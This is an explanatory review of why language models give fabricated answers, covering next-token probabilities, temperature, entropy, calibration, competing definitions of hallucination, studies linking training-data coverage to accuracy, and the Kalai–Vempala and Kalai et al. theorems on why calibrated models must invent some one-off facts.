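# How training-data coverage and probability spread relate to fabricated answers in language models

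## How a model turns its training text into probabilities over answers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use chatbots to look things up, and sometimes the answer is specific, plausible and false. Most researchers call this hallucination. Fabrication is a narrower term for an invented name, date or title given as fact. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). The chatbots gave three unrelated expansions, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and all three were wrong.

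A model's training text mentions some subjects thousands of times and others once or never. Coverage is how often, and in how many forms, that text states a fact or describes a subject. Coverage clearly affects accuracy, since models rarely get a country's capital wrong but often get an obscure person's birthday wrong. Researchers disagree about how it does so, and much of the dispute concerns how dense, moderate or thin coverage affects a model's probabilities.

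### From text to probabilities

Models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into the next-token distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to one.

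An answer emerges one token at a time. Suppose the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The network computes a distribution in which "Charles" stands high, because the training text contains a great many questions followed by their answers and a great deal about Darwin. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, where "Darwin" now stands high. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of a response. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these steps:

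P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If "Charles" had a probability of 0.90 and "Darwin" had a probability of 0.99 after it, the full name would have a probability of 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.89. "It was Darwin" gives the same answer but has its own probability, so the answer's total probability is the sum over all the ways of wording it.

A model learns its probabilities in pretraining. At each position in an enormous body of text, the corpus, the network assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability, and an optimization procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty. If one word follows a context 60 times in 100 in the corpus and another follows it 25 times, the penalty is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25. *The Probabilistic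 Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that reducing the average penalty amounts to fitting the corpus at every context at once, with each context weighted by its frequency. Coverage therefore affects training directly. Thousands of sentences about Canberra contribute thousands of corrections in the same direction, while a birthday printed in a single obituary contributes very few.

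A lookup table of the corpus would fit it perfectly but be useless, because it would give every new sentence a probability of zero. A neural network avoids this by representing similar contexts in similar ways, so that a correction made in one context carries over to others. This lets it write new sentences, but also lets it produce fluent fabrications. After the words "was born on", a network that has processed thousands of other people's birthdays will put nearly all its probability on dates, even if the corpus never gives that person's date of birth. The training penalty depends only on the text, not on the world outside it, so a high probability means that an answer is typical, not that it is correct, as Aboulalaâ writes.

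Pretraining produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token. Base models make poor assistants. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and continued with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Later stages of training, called post-training, turn a base model into an assistant. They train it on sample instructions with good responses, on pairs of responses where people or another model have marked which one they prefer, and on problems whose answers a program can check.

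All of these stages move probability from some outputs to others. Because "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, they also change the probability of abstention, which means declining to answer. In one pair that the textbook adapts from a public preference data set, the preferred response defines malaria and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is." Training on such a pair makes the definition more likely and the admission less likely, which is harmless for malaria but can be harmful for questions that the model cannot answer.

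### Picking an answer, and measuring the spread

Producing an answer requires choosing a token from the probability distribution at each step. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, so the same model always gives the same reply to the same question. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, where the length of each piece is proportional to its token's probability. Even if a token with probability 0.45 has the longest piece, more than half of the throws land elsewhere. Chatbots generally sample, usually after excluding the least likely tokens.

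Temperature is a setting that controls how evenly probability is spread over the candidates. The program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. An earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives an example with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". At temperature 1, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. At 0.5, "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy choice. At 10, the four are almost level, between 0.23 and 0.27. Because temperature doesn't change the candidates' order, it can make an unlikely answer more or less frequent but can't make a right answer more probable than a wrong one that outranks it.

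Entropy is the usual measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads. It is minus the sum of p ln p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome, and its unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely, when it equals the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes. Because one answer can be worded in many ways, researchers often group answers by meaning before computing entropy, and call the result semantic entropy.

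Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are right. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster who gave the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

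### Three invented cases

The table shows a made-up distribution for each of three kinds of question. To keep the arithmetic simple, each answer counts as a single token with a single wording. The composer is a fictitious man from Graz who has a short encyclopedia entry and a few dozen concert notices.

| Question | Probabilities | Entropy | Greedy choice | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra 0.97, Sydney 0.02, Melbourne 0.01 | 0.15 nats | Canberra, always right | Right 97 times in 100 |
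| Birthday of an obscure person | 1/365 on every date | 5.90 nats | One arbitrary date, almost certainly wrong | A different date nearly every time, right once in 365 |
| Birthplace of the composer | Vienna 0.60, Graz 0.25, Linz 0.15 | 0.94 nats | Vienna, always wrong | Wrong 75 times in 100, usually with Vienna |

Sampling may occasionally produce "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "Canberra" above 0.999, so "Sydney" almost never appears.

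When the probability is spread evenly over every possible birthday, no method of picking a date makes the answer reliable. Greedy decoding picks whichever date a tiny rounding difference favors, and picks it every time. Changing the temperature leaves the spread even. The distribution is still perfectly calibrated, because each date has a probability of 1 in 365 and is right 1 time in 365. The error comes from naming a date at all when "I don't know" would have been true. Under sampling, unlike greedy decoding, asking again will usually produce a different date, which gives the user good reason to believe neither. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong.

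Asking the model twice is a poor check on its answer for the composer's birthplace. Two samples agree about 45% of the time, and when they do, they are wrong in 86 cases out of 100. Asking a hundred times and keeping the most common answer gives Vienna practically every time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which a cautious user might do to get steadier answers, raises the probability of Vienna from 0.60 to 0.81 and cuts that of Graz from 0.25 to 0.14. Under greedy choice, the model gives the same plausible city on every attempt, just as it does for the capital of Australia. A reader has no cue to doubt the answer, since Vienna is where one would expect an Austrian composer to come from.

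Entropy is a limited guide to whether an answer is wrong, because it depends only on the probabilities and not on which answer is true. A threshold of 3 nats, about halfway between the entropies for the capital and the birthday, would flag the birthday question but miss the composer question. A threshold below 0.94 would flag the composer question, but also every question on which a model puts 0.60 on the right answer and splits the rest in the same way. If the 0.97 had been on Sydney, the entropy would still be 0.15. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about real systems and adds that a model trained to decline during post-training also produces "I don't know" with low entropy. Low entropy can therefore accompany a fact, a falsehood or a refusal. The composer question's 0.94 nats is close to the maximum of 1.10 for a choice among three cities, so a confident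 error, with nearly all the probability on the wrong answer, would be harder to detect.

A calibrated model can still give the composer as a wrong answer. If the model is right on 60% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.60, it is wrong on the other 40%, and the composer is one of those wrong answers.

Distributions somewhat like his do occur. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, at the step where each commits to its answer. Depending on the model, 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs came from distributions that still gave the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2. The match is loose because this figure does not show how much probability any one wrong answer had, but a wrong answer often coexists with a fair amount of probability on the right one.

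### Two definitions of hallucination

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word's use in this field to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers applied it to any statement the source document did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a source text, many authors extended it to false statements in general. The paper gives the example of a model that receives a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who study summarization might call that reply a hallucination, while those who study question answering might not.

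*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses the stricter of the two current definitions of hallucination, which is an answer inconsistent with the training data or the input. It treats factuality, meaning correctness about the world, separately. In one example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 that answer is false, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another, a model receives a document saying that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and, when asked what the document says, answers Paris. *HalluLens* counts this as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games were in Paris. It also counts a model's description of Storyhouse, a Hong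 Kong bookstore that does not exist.

Bang and colleagues defend the distinction on practical grounds. Abstaining prevents hallucination without adding knowledge, whereas supplying documents adds knowledge, so progress on each needs its own test. The definition suits experiments in which researchers control what a model learns from, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses a version of it in this way. The definition is harder to apply to commercial models, because their developers seldom publish the training data. HalluLens has to assume that the data includes Wikipedia, and its questions about missing knowledge are about things that do not exist.

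The broader definition covers any false statement, or any false statement that is plausible. OpenAI describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", and Jurafsky and Martin describe them as text that is factually incorrect, especially where it invents people or facts. Anyone with a reference work can check an answer against this definition, but it groups the outdated Tokyo answer with the imaginary bookstore, though their causes differ. A claim that some method cuts hallucinations by 40% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors were counted.

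This discussion covers only false answers that a model gives from memory, without consulting a document or running a search. It excludes misread documents and bad summaries.

### Five explanations

Researchers have offered five main explanations for fabricated answers. The simplest is that the training text states the fact too rarely for the model to learn to favor it. A second, statistical explanation is that a calibrated base model must get some arbitrary facts wrong, at a rate tied to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. Other researchers describe fabrication as guessing, which should produce a wide probability spread and answers that change from one attempt to the next. A rival explanation is that the model has often learned the right answer but gives a more strongly associated one instead, such as Vienna when the answer is Graz. The last explanation is that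 post-training and the tests developers use to compare models reward a lucky guess but not "I don't know".

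## The view that fabrication comes from thin coverage

On the coverage view, a language model answers correctly about facts its training corpus repeats and invents answers about facts the corpus barely mentions. Repetition matters even more because training on unrelated text gradually makes a model forget what it learned from each statement of a fact. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, credit this finding to earlier work by Chang and colleagues. A model is therefore more likely to retain that Canberra is Australia's capital, which the corpus states often, than a birthday given in a single obituary.

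In its strongest form, the view is that removing the documents that state a fact from the training data will make a model get it wrong, and that adding enough of them will fix the error. This would explain why fabricated answers are so fluent, since training data covers the form of an answer far better than its content, and why they are most common for obscure people and minor books. The view is still current. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the literature on facts that web text mentions infrequently and on how training loses or distorts them.

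### Counting documents and page views

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured coverage directly in the training text. For a trivia question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They processed 2.1 terabytes of text with an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to encyclopedia entries. The count is a rough measure of coverage. When they read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

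Even so, accuracy rose steeply with the count. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the corpus held around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it held 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Separate counts of the documents that mention the subject (such as Dante) and those that mention the answer (such as Florence) also predicted accuracy overall, but not when the two appeared together in fewer than five documents. Accuracy therefore depends on how often the text connects the subject to the answer, and even a famous subject can have facts that almost no document states.

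Kandpal and colleagues checked whether rare questions are simply harder by testing people who had the relevant Wikipedia page. These people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test causation, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web pages, and trained a second one after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions at each level of coverage. The deletions removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

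This is the best causal evidence from ordinary text, but it shows only that coverage is necessary for most of these answers, not that it is enough. With 10,000 documents connecting question and answer, BLOOM-176B still missed more than a third of the questions. Strict marking, which required an exact match to a listed answer, may explain some of those misses, but thin coverage can hardly explain the rest.

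Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They gave it to ten models and correlated the logarithm of page views with whether each answer was right. The correlation was about 0.4 for the strongest model, a version of GPT-3, and about 0.1 for one of the smallest. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models from 6 billion parameters up to GPT-3 all scored between 15% and 19%. Greater size mainly improved answers about popular subjects.

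Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts improved with model size, but very slowly. Extending their trend line, they estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Both results are now dated, and the estimate assumes that nothing changes except size.

On PopQA questions that ask which country a place is in, models were highly accurate and did about as well on obscure places as on famous ones. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to clues in the names, since a village with a Polish-looking name is probably in Poland. A model can therefore be right about something its corpus hardly mentions, as long as the typical answer is also the true one. When it isn't, the same kind of guess produces an error, such as placing the composer from Graz in Vienna.

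If popularity predicts which questions a model will get wrong, a developer can use it to decide when to help the model. The usual method is retrieval, in which a search program finds a passage and adds it to the question. Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval improved accuracy most for unpopular subjects. It corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of all questions but turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. Most of the difference came from the search results. The retrieved passage contained the right answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected, but for only 14% of those it made wrong.

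They therefore set a page-view threshold for each type of question, tuned on a separate set of questions. The system retrieved a passage for questions below the threshold and let the model answer from memory above it. Their best version, which also had GPT-3 generate a background passage for some questions, answered 46.5% of questions correctly. That was 5.3 points above the best method that handled every question the same way, and GPT-3 alone scored about 35%. The decision to retrieve depends only on the question, so the system doesn't need to measure the model's uncertainty. Most of the answers were still wrong, and a rule based on popularity doesn't reduce errors on popular subjects.

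### Frequency groups and paired questions

All of these figures measure accuracy, so a low score might include refusals as well as false answers. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured false statements. They ranked the subjects of Wikipedia articles by how often Wikipedia's text mentions them, kept the top 5,000 and split these into ten groups. They then asked ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B to introduce about 100 subjects from each group. GPT-4 broke each reply into factual statements and judged them. On a sample of replies to other questions, its judgments had matched human annotators' judgments more than 90% of the time.

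The rate of false statements rose as frequency fell, but in three steps instead of a smooth slope. It was lowest in the first group, which accounted for over 85% of all mentions, and high across most of the rest. The steps may reflect a threshold, although with two models and about 100 subjects per group they could partly be noise. All of these subjects were common, which is a bigger problem for the simple view. Even a subject in the tenth group was among the 5,000 that Wikipedia mentions most, out of millions of articles. If the models invented things about those subjects too, then either "thin" coverage begins at a surprisingly high level or frequency is a proxy for something else.

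A gap between famous and obscure subjects may partly be a gap between easy and hard questions, because people ask different things about a king than about a parish church. *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed this difference by pairing a well-connected subject with a poorly connected one of the same kind, such as two universities, and using a single question that fits both. The benchmark has 283,455 such pairs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions, and three postgraduate researchers who checked 200 pairs judged 95.5% of them sound.

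All the models tested did worse on the obscure half. GPT-4o fell from 93.9% to 85.8%, and Llama-3-Instruct 8B fell from 80.7% to 69.0%. Uncertainty also rose, as measured by token probabilities for the open models and by stated confidence for the commercial ones. Since only the subject changes within a pair, question difficulty can't explain the drop.

The gap is much smaller than the one Kandpal and colleagues found, partly because the questions are multiple choice. A model with no information still scores about 25%, and it can't decline to answer or invent an answer of its own. When Zong and colleagues took uncertainty into account as well as the chosen option, the gap for Llama-3.1-Instruct 8B widened from about 11 points to 17, apparently because many of its correct answers about obscure subjects had been guesses.

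### Models whose training facts are known

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) set coverage in advance in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, whereas studies of real corpora have to estimate it. A knowledge graph is a database of facts in the form subject, relation, object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters only on such facts. Each fact appeared once in the training data, so the number of passes through the data equals the number of times a model was trained on each fact. They then gave the models a subject and a relation to complete, and counted an answer as a hallucination if the resulting fact was not in the graph.

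The models needed 20 or more passes to approach their lowest error rate on facts they had trained on. Commercial developers usually train for one pass or a few, so a fact that appears once in their corpus gets far fewer exposures. The comparison is loose, since ordinary prose gives a model related facts and context that a bare list lacks, but it suggests why a model retains so little from a single obituary.

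The largest model, trained longest on the smallest data set (about 6.5 million facts), still gave false answers about 5% of the time on facts from its training data. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut this to about 1.5%, so most of those errors came from random sampling. But at the lower temperature, the model also gave fewer of the right answers to questions that have several, such as which tracks are on an album.

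On facts outside the training data, no model got its error rate below 50%. This contrast between 5% and 50% is the clearest result for the coverage view. It also qualifies that view, because the best models were right about nearly half of the facts they had never trained on, presumably by inferring them from similar ones. The test also required an answer every time, so it shows how often a model that lacks a fact would be wrong if it answered, but doesn't show whether the model could decline to answer.

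Adding more text doesn't necessarily reduce fabrication, because coverage helps when facts are repeated, and a larger corpus may not repeat them more often. At a fixed model size, adding new facts raised the error rate, since each one took up capacity without reinforcing the others. To get errors on training facts down to 5%, Hron and colleagues needed models about ten times larger than the size then considered best for that amount of text. More passes over the training data eventually made answers about unseen facts worse. A separately trained detector also had more difficulty finding the errors that remained in larger models.

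Zucchet and colleagues tracked how a network learns facts during training. They invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and trained a small network on an endless supply of newly worded biographies. They tested it on sentence patterns held back from each person's training biographies, so it couldn't succeed by reciting a sentence. They compared its performance with that of an ideal guesser who knows how common each attribute value is but nothing about any individual. For a birthplace drawn from 800 cities, that guesser's distribution has an entropy of ln 800, or about 6.7 nats.

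The network learned in three phases. It quickly matched the ideal guesser, then made no visible progress for a long time, and finally began to learn which attributes belonged to whom. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which fits the idea that a network must encounter examples of the same person several times before it can detect that attributes go with names. During the plateau, the network was developing the internal routes that carry information from a name to an answer. When the researchers gave a new network the routes from a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

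Coverage of one person also affected how the network learned about others. Making some people much more frequent in the training data shortened the plateau, because the network could develop a recall mechanism on them and then apply it to everyone. Too much inequality was counterproductive, and the rarest people always determined how long the last phase took. Famous subjects therefore help a model learn about obscure ones, up to a point. A raw count of one subject's mentions doesn't capture this effect.

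The strongest evidence against a pure coverage view comes from the network's predictions about people who appeared in no biography. At the plateau, these predictions were spread as widely as the ideal guesser's. Once the network began to learn about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident false predictions about the people who weren't there, though with less confidence than about those it had trained on. Coverage of the absent people was zero throughout, so a change in it can't have caused this. The network had learned to predict one particular city for a name, and it did so even for names it hadn't trained on. Thin coverage explains why the network lacked the right answer, but its confidence in a wrong one came from good coverage of other people.

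Adding the missing facts later was also difficult. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training the model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this.

### Popularity as a substitute for coverage

Most researchers lack access to the training text, so they estimate coverage indirectly. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested one common substitute, the number of facts in the knowledge graph Wikidata that involve an entity. For a large subset of Wikidata, the researchers compared this number with how often any of the entity's names appeared in Dolma, the public 11-terabyte corpus behind the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. The correlation between the logarithms of the two counts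 was 0.29, so one logarithm accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other (0.29 squared). The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26.

This applies most directly to ComparisonQA, which defines a frequent entity as one with many relations in DBpedia, a similar database. It applies less to PopQA, which uses page views, a measure He and colleagues didn't test. Their own count is also noisy, because a search for a name finds everything that shares it, and this would lower the correlation. Counts from different corpora do seem to rank questions similarly. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

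Popularity is a poor substitute for coverage, but that doesn't refute the coverage view. Random error in a measure usually weakens the observed relationship, so the true effect of coverage could be larger than the popularity studies report. The error does make individual predictions less reliable: a page-view threshold will fail to flag some questions about popular subjects whose relevant facts are rare in the corpus, and will flag others that the model would have answered correctly.

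How well training data covers a fact may depend on the direction in which the fact is stated. He et al. asked OLMo models to confirm the same relationship in both directions, for example that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul and that Raul has a sibling named Diego. They then looked at married couples in which one spouse appears over 100,000 times in Dolma and the other fewer than 1,000 times. OLMo2-32B confirmed 71% of these marriages when the question began with the famous spouse and 45% when it began with the obscure one. When both spouses were famous, the direction made no significant difference. All the statements were true, so a tendency to say yes would inflate both figures, but it wouldn't obviously produce the gap between them. The researchers conjecture that sentences usually start with the famous person, so the corpus covers the fact well in one direction and thinly in the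 other.

### The exception of medical codes

The clearest negative result comes from hospital records. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 for the SNOMED CT code of each medical term in a set of discharge summaries. SNOMED CT is a standard vocabulary that gives every concept a numerical identifier, so anyone can check whether a code exists. Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of the codes the models produced did not exist in the edition they were supposed to use.

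How common a concept was had almost no relation to how often the models invented a code for it. The researchers estimated how common each concept is from 100,000 discharge summaries and found a correlation of −0.04. This was statistically significant, with slightly more invented codes for rarer concepts, but far too weak to be useful. The terms with the most invented codes were mostly everyday abbreviations from blood tests, such as WBC for white blood cells and MCV for the average volume of a red cell. On a simple coverage view, these should be among the medical terms least likely to get invented codes.

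The kind of task probably explains much of this. A doctor writes "WBC" in a discharge summary without adding its SNOMED code, so the term's frequency is a poor measure of how often the two appear together. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often names and answers appeared together, and they had already found that a name's frequency alone predicts nothing when the text rarely links it to the answer. The codes are also arbitrary, so the model can't infer the digits from the term as it might infer the country of a village. A single wrong digit usually yields a code that doesn't exist.

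The invented codes look like the output of a model that has learned the format of the codes but not their content. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, calculated from the other digits. Most of the invented codes were malformed, and in most of the tests, more than 99% of the malformed codes had a wrong check digit. Models also invented codes somewhat more often for highly specific concepts. Born and colleagues suggest that training data contain fewer of those codes, which fits the coverage explanation, but the correlation was weak (0.09). Retrieval almost eliminated the invented codes, as expected if the models had not learned which code goes with which term, but the systems with retrieval also missed most of the terms they were supposed to code.

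The test may also understate the role of frequency. Born and colleagues appear to have used raw counts, whereas Mallen and colleagues took logarithms. With raw counts, a few very common concepts can dominate a correlation, and here the common blood tests were the ones that went wrong. The correlation also counts only nonexistent codes. It leaves out real codes for the wrong concept, which are also specific, plausible and false. When the researchers marked the terms in advance, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code 45% of the time, a nonexistent code 14% of the time, and a real code for the wrong concept 41% of the time.

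So the medical result counts strongly against using a subject's popularity to predict fabrication, but only weakly against the claim that models fabricate facts that rarely appear in their training data. To test that claim, someone would have to count how often medical terms appear together with their codes in an open corpus such as Dolma, and compare the counts with the errors of a model trained on it. Born and colleagues couldn't do this with the commercial models they tested.

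## The argument that a calibrated model must invent some one-off facts

Thin coverage explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it then names a specific date or title instead of writing something vaguer or "I don't know". According to one statistical argument, this happens because a model that predicts text well must generate some plausible falsehoods, even if its corpus contains no errors. Under this argument, a simple count of the corpus gives a minimum rate for these falsehoods.

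*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) illustrates the conflict with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", since people often write such sentences. But if a model makes up sentences of this kind as often as people write them, nearly all of them will be false, because most combinations of person, dish, place and day never happened.

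### Counting what a sample has missed

The argument relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a corpus consists of 20 birthday notices. Six are about Einstein, four about Darwin, three about Marie Curie and two about Turing, and five obscure people have one notice each. The missing mass is the probability that the next notice will be about someone who isn't yet in the corpus. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of items that appear exactly once divided by the sample size, here 5/20, or 25%.

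Leaving out one notice at a time shows why this works. The subject of the omitted notice would be new to a reader of the other 19 only if that notice was one of the five one-offs. Those are a quarter of the total, so the next notice should have a new subject about a quarter of the time. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many people exist.

This fraction is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. Its denominator is the number of notices, not the number of people. In the example, five of the nine people (56%) appear once, but the singleton rate is five out of 20 notices, or 25%.

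The estimate improves with the square root of the sample size. Under a guarantee in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an estimate from a million independent notices would be within about half a percentage point of the true value at least 95% of the time. With 20 notices, the guaranteed margin is so wide that it rules out no possible value.

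Kalai and Vempala give reasons to expect that many facts appear only once, even in a corpus the size of the web. Developers remove duplicate documents, the minutes of public meetings contain details that nobody repeats, and in many heavy-tailed data sets a constant share of items appears once, however large the sample. They don't measure the rate of such facts in a real corpus, and for posts about who ate what, they suppose that it is one half.

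### The theorem of Kalai and Vempala

The 2024 theorem concerns a model that generates text without a prompt, and it rests on four assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact.
- Every statement in the corpus is true, and the documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
- False statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones.
- The facts are arbitrary. Given the corpus, all statements outside it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in future text.

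The last assumption, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity, excludes facts that a model could work out from a rule. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without that pair appearing in its training data, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong.

Here, a model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives any particular probability appear in real text with that frequency on average. The definition applies to whole statements because calibration on single words is too easy to achieve. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, were calibrated on single words but produced mostly gibberish.

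With probability of at least 99%, any training method then yields a model for which

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true statements / number of false ones) − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents. If half of all posts about lunches are one-offs and the other terms are negligible, a calibrated model will fabricate at least half of the lunch posts it generates.

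The proof has two main steps. First, some future text will state facts that are missing from the corpus, and the singleton rate estimates what share will do so. A calibrated model must give about the same share of its probability to statements outside the corpus, because otherwise its probability for the statements it has seen would exceed their frequency in future text. Second, nothing in the corpus distinguishes the true statements outside it from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

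No general lower bound on the fabrication rate could be much higher than the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that recites facts from the corpus most of the time, but picks a random statement from outside the corpus with probability equal to the singleton rate. The program is useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated, and its fabrication rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

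The third term in the formula limits where the theorem applies. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for each true one, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82. With a singleton rate of 0.20, the lower bound would be negative, and the theorem would not guarantee any fabrication. The theorem is better suited to statements like the one about the sandwich, which have so many false variants that the third term is close to zero.

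### From judging answers to producing them

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, adds questions and the option to abstain, both of which the 2024 theorem lacks. Its central idea is that producing valid answers is at least as hard as recognizing them.

The set-up divides all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half the items in a recognition test come from real text, which the theory assumes to be valid, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Theorem 1 then relates the share of generated responses that are errors to the share of test items that the model misjudges:

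error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and the share of real text those responses make up.

The factor of two comes from one of the two ways a model can fail the test, which is accepting an error. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. An accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

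A model can also reject valid responses. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, it gives about 30% of its probability to the responses it rejects. Very little of this can go to valid responses, since there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|E|. Almost all of the 30% therefore goes to errors, again a share about twice the 15%.

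For a single birthday, the bound in Theorem 1 can nearly equal the actual error rate. A model that has no information about a person gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half the test. Leaving abstention aside, the theorem then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

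Theorem 2 extends the result to many questions. It replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any question. It also assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training data.

A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem accounts for this through δ. Suppose that 90% of the responses to a question in the text are answers and 10% are "I don't know". The model gives all its probability to "I don't know", so δ is 0.9 and the bound no longer implies any errors.

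Pretraining works against such gaps. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to the responses above the threshold, but these make up 60% of real text. Multiplying their probabilities by 1.5, and then rescaling everything to add up to one, raises their share to 60% and lowers the training penalty. More generally, if the model's share is q and the text's share is r, multiplying by a factor s changes the average penalty by

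ln(1 − q + sq) − r ln s

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is q − r, which has magnitude δ. If δ is above zero, the model could still reduce its penalty by changing s. Training that reaches a minimum should therefore leave δ near zero, provided the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns only one threshold. Even a model that gives every response the same probability has a δ of zero. OpenAI reproduces a plot for GPT-4 as evidence that base models are calibrated in practice. In the plot, the model's probabilities closely match its accuracy before reinforcement learning and match it less well afterwards. The plot covers multiple-choice questions with four options, so it is only indirect evidence about open-ended questions.

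### A bound for birthdays

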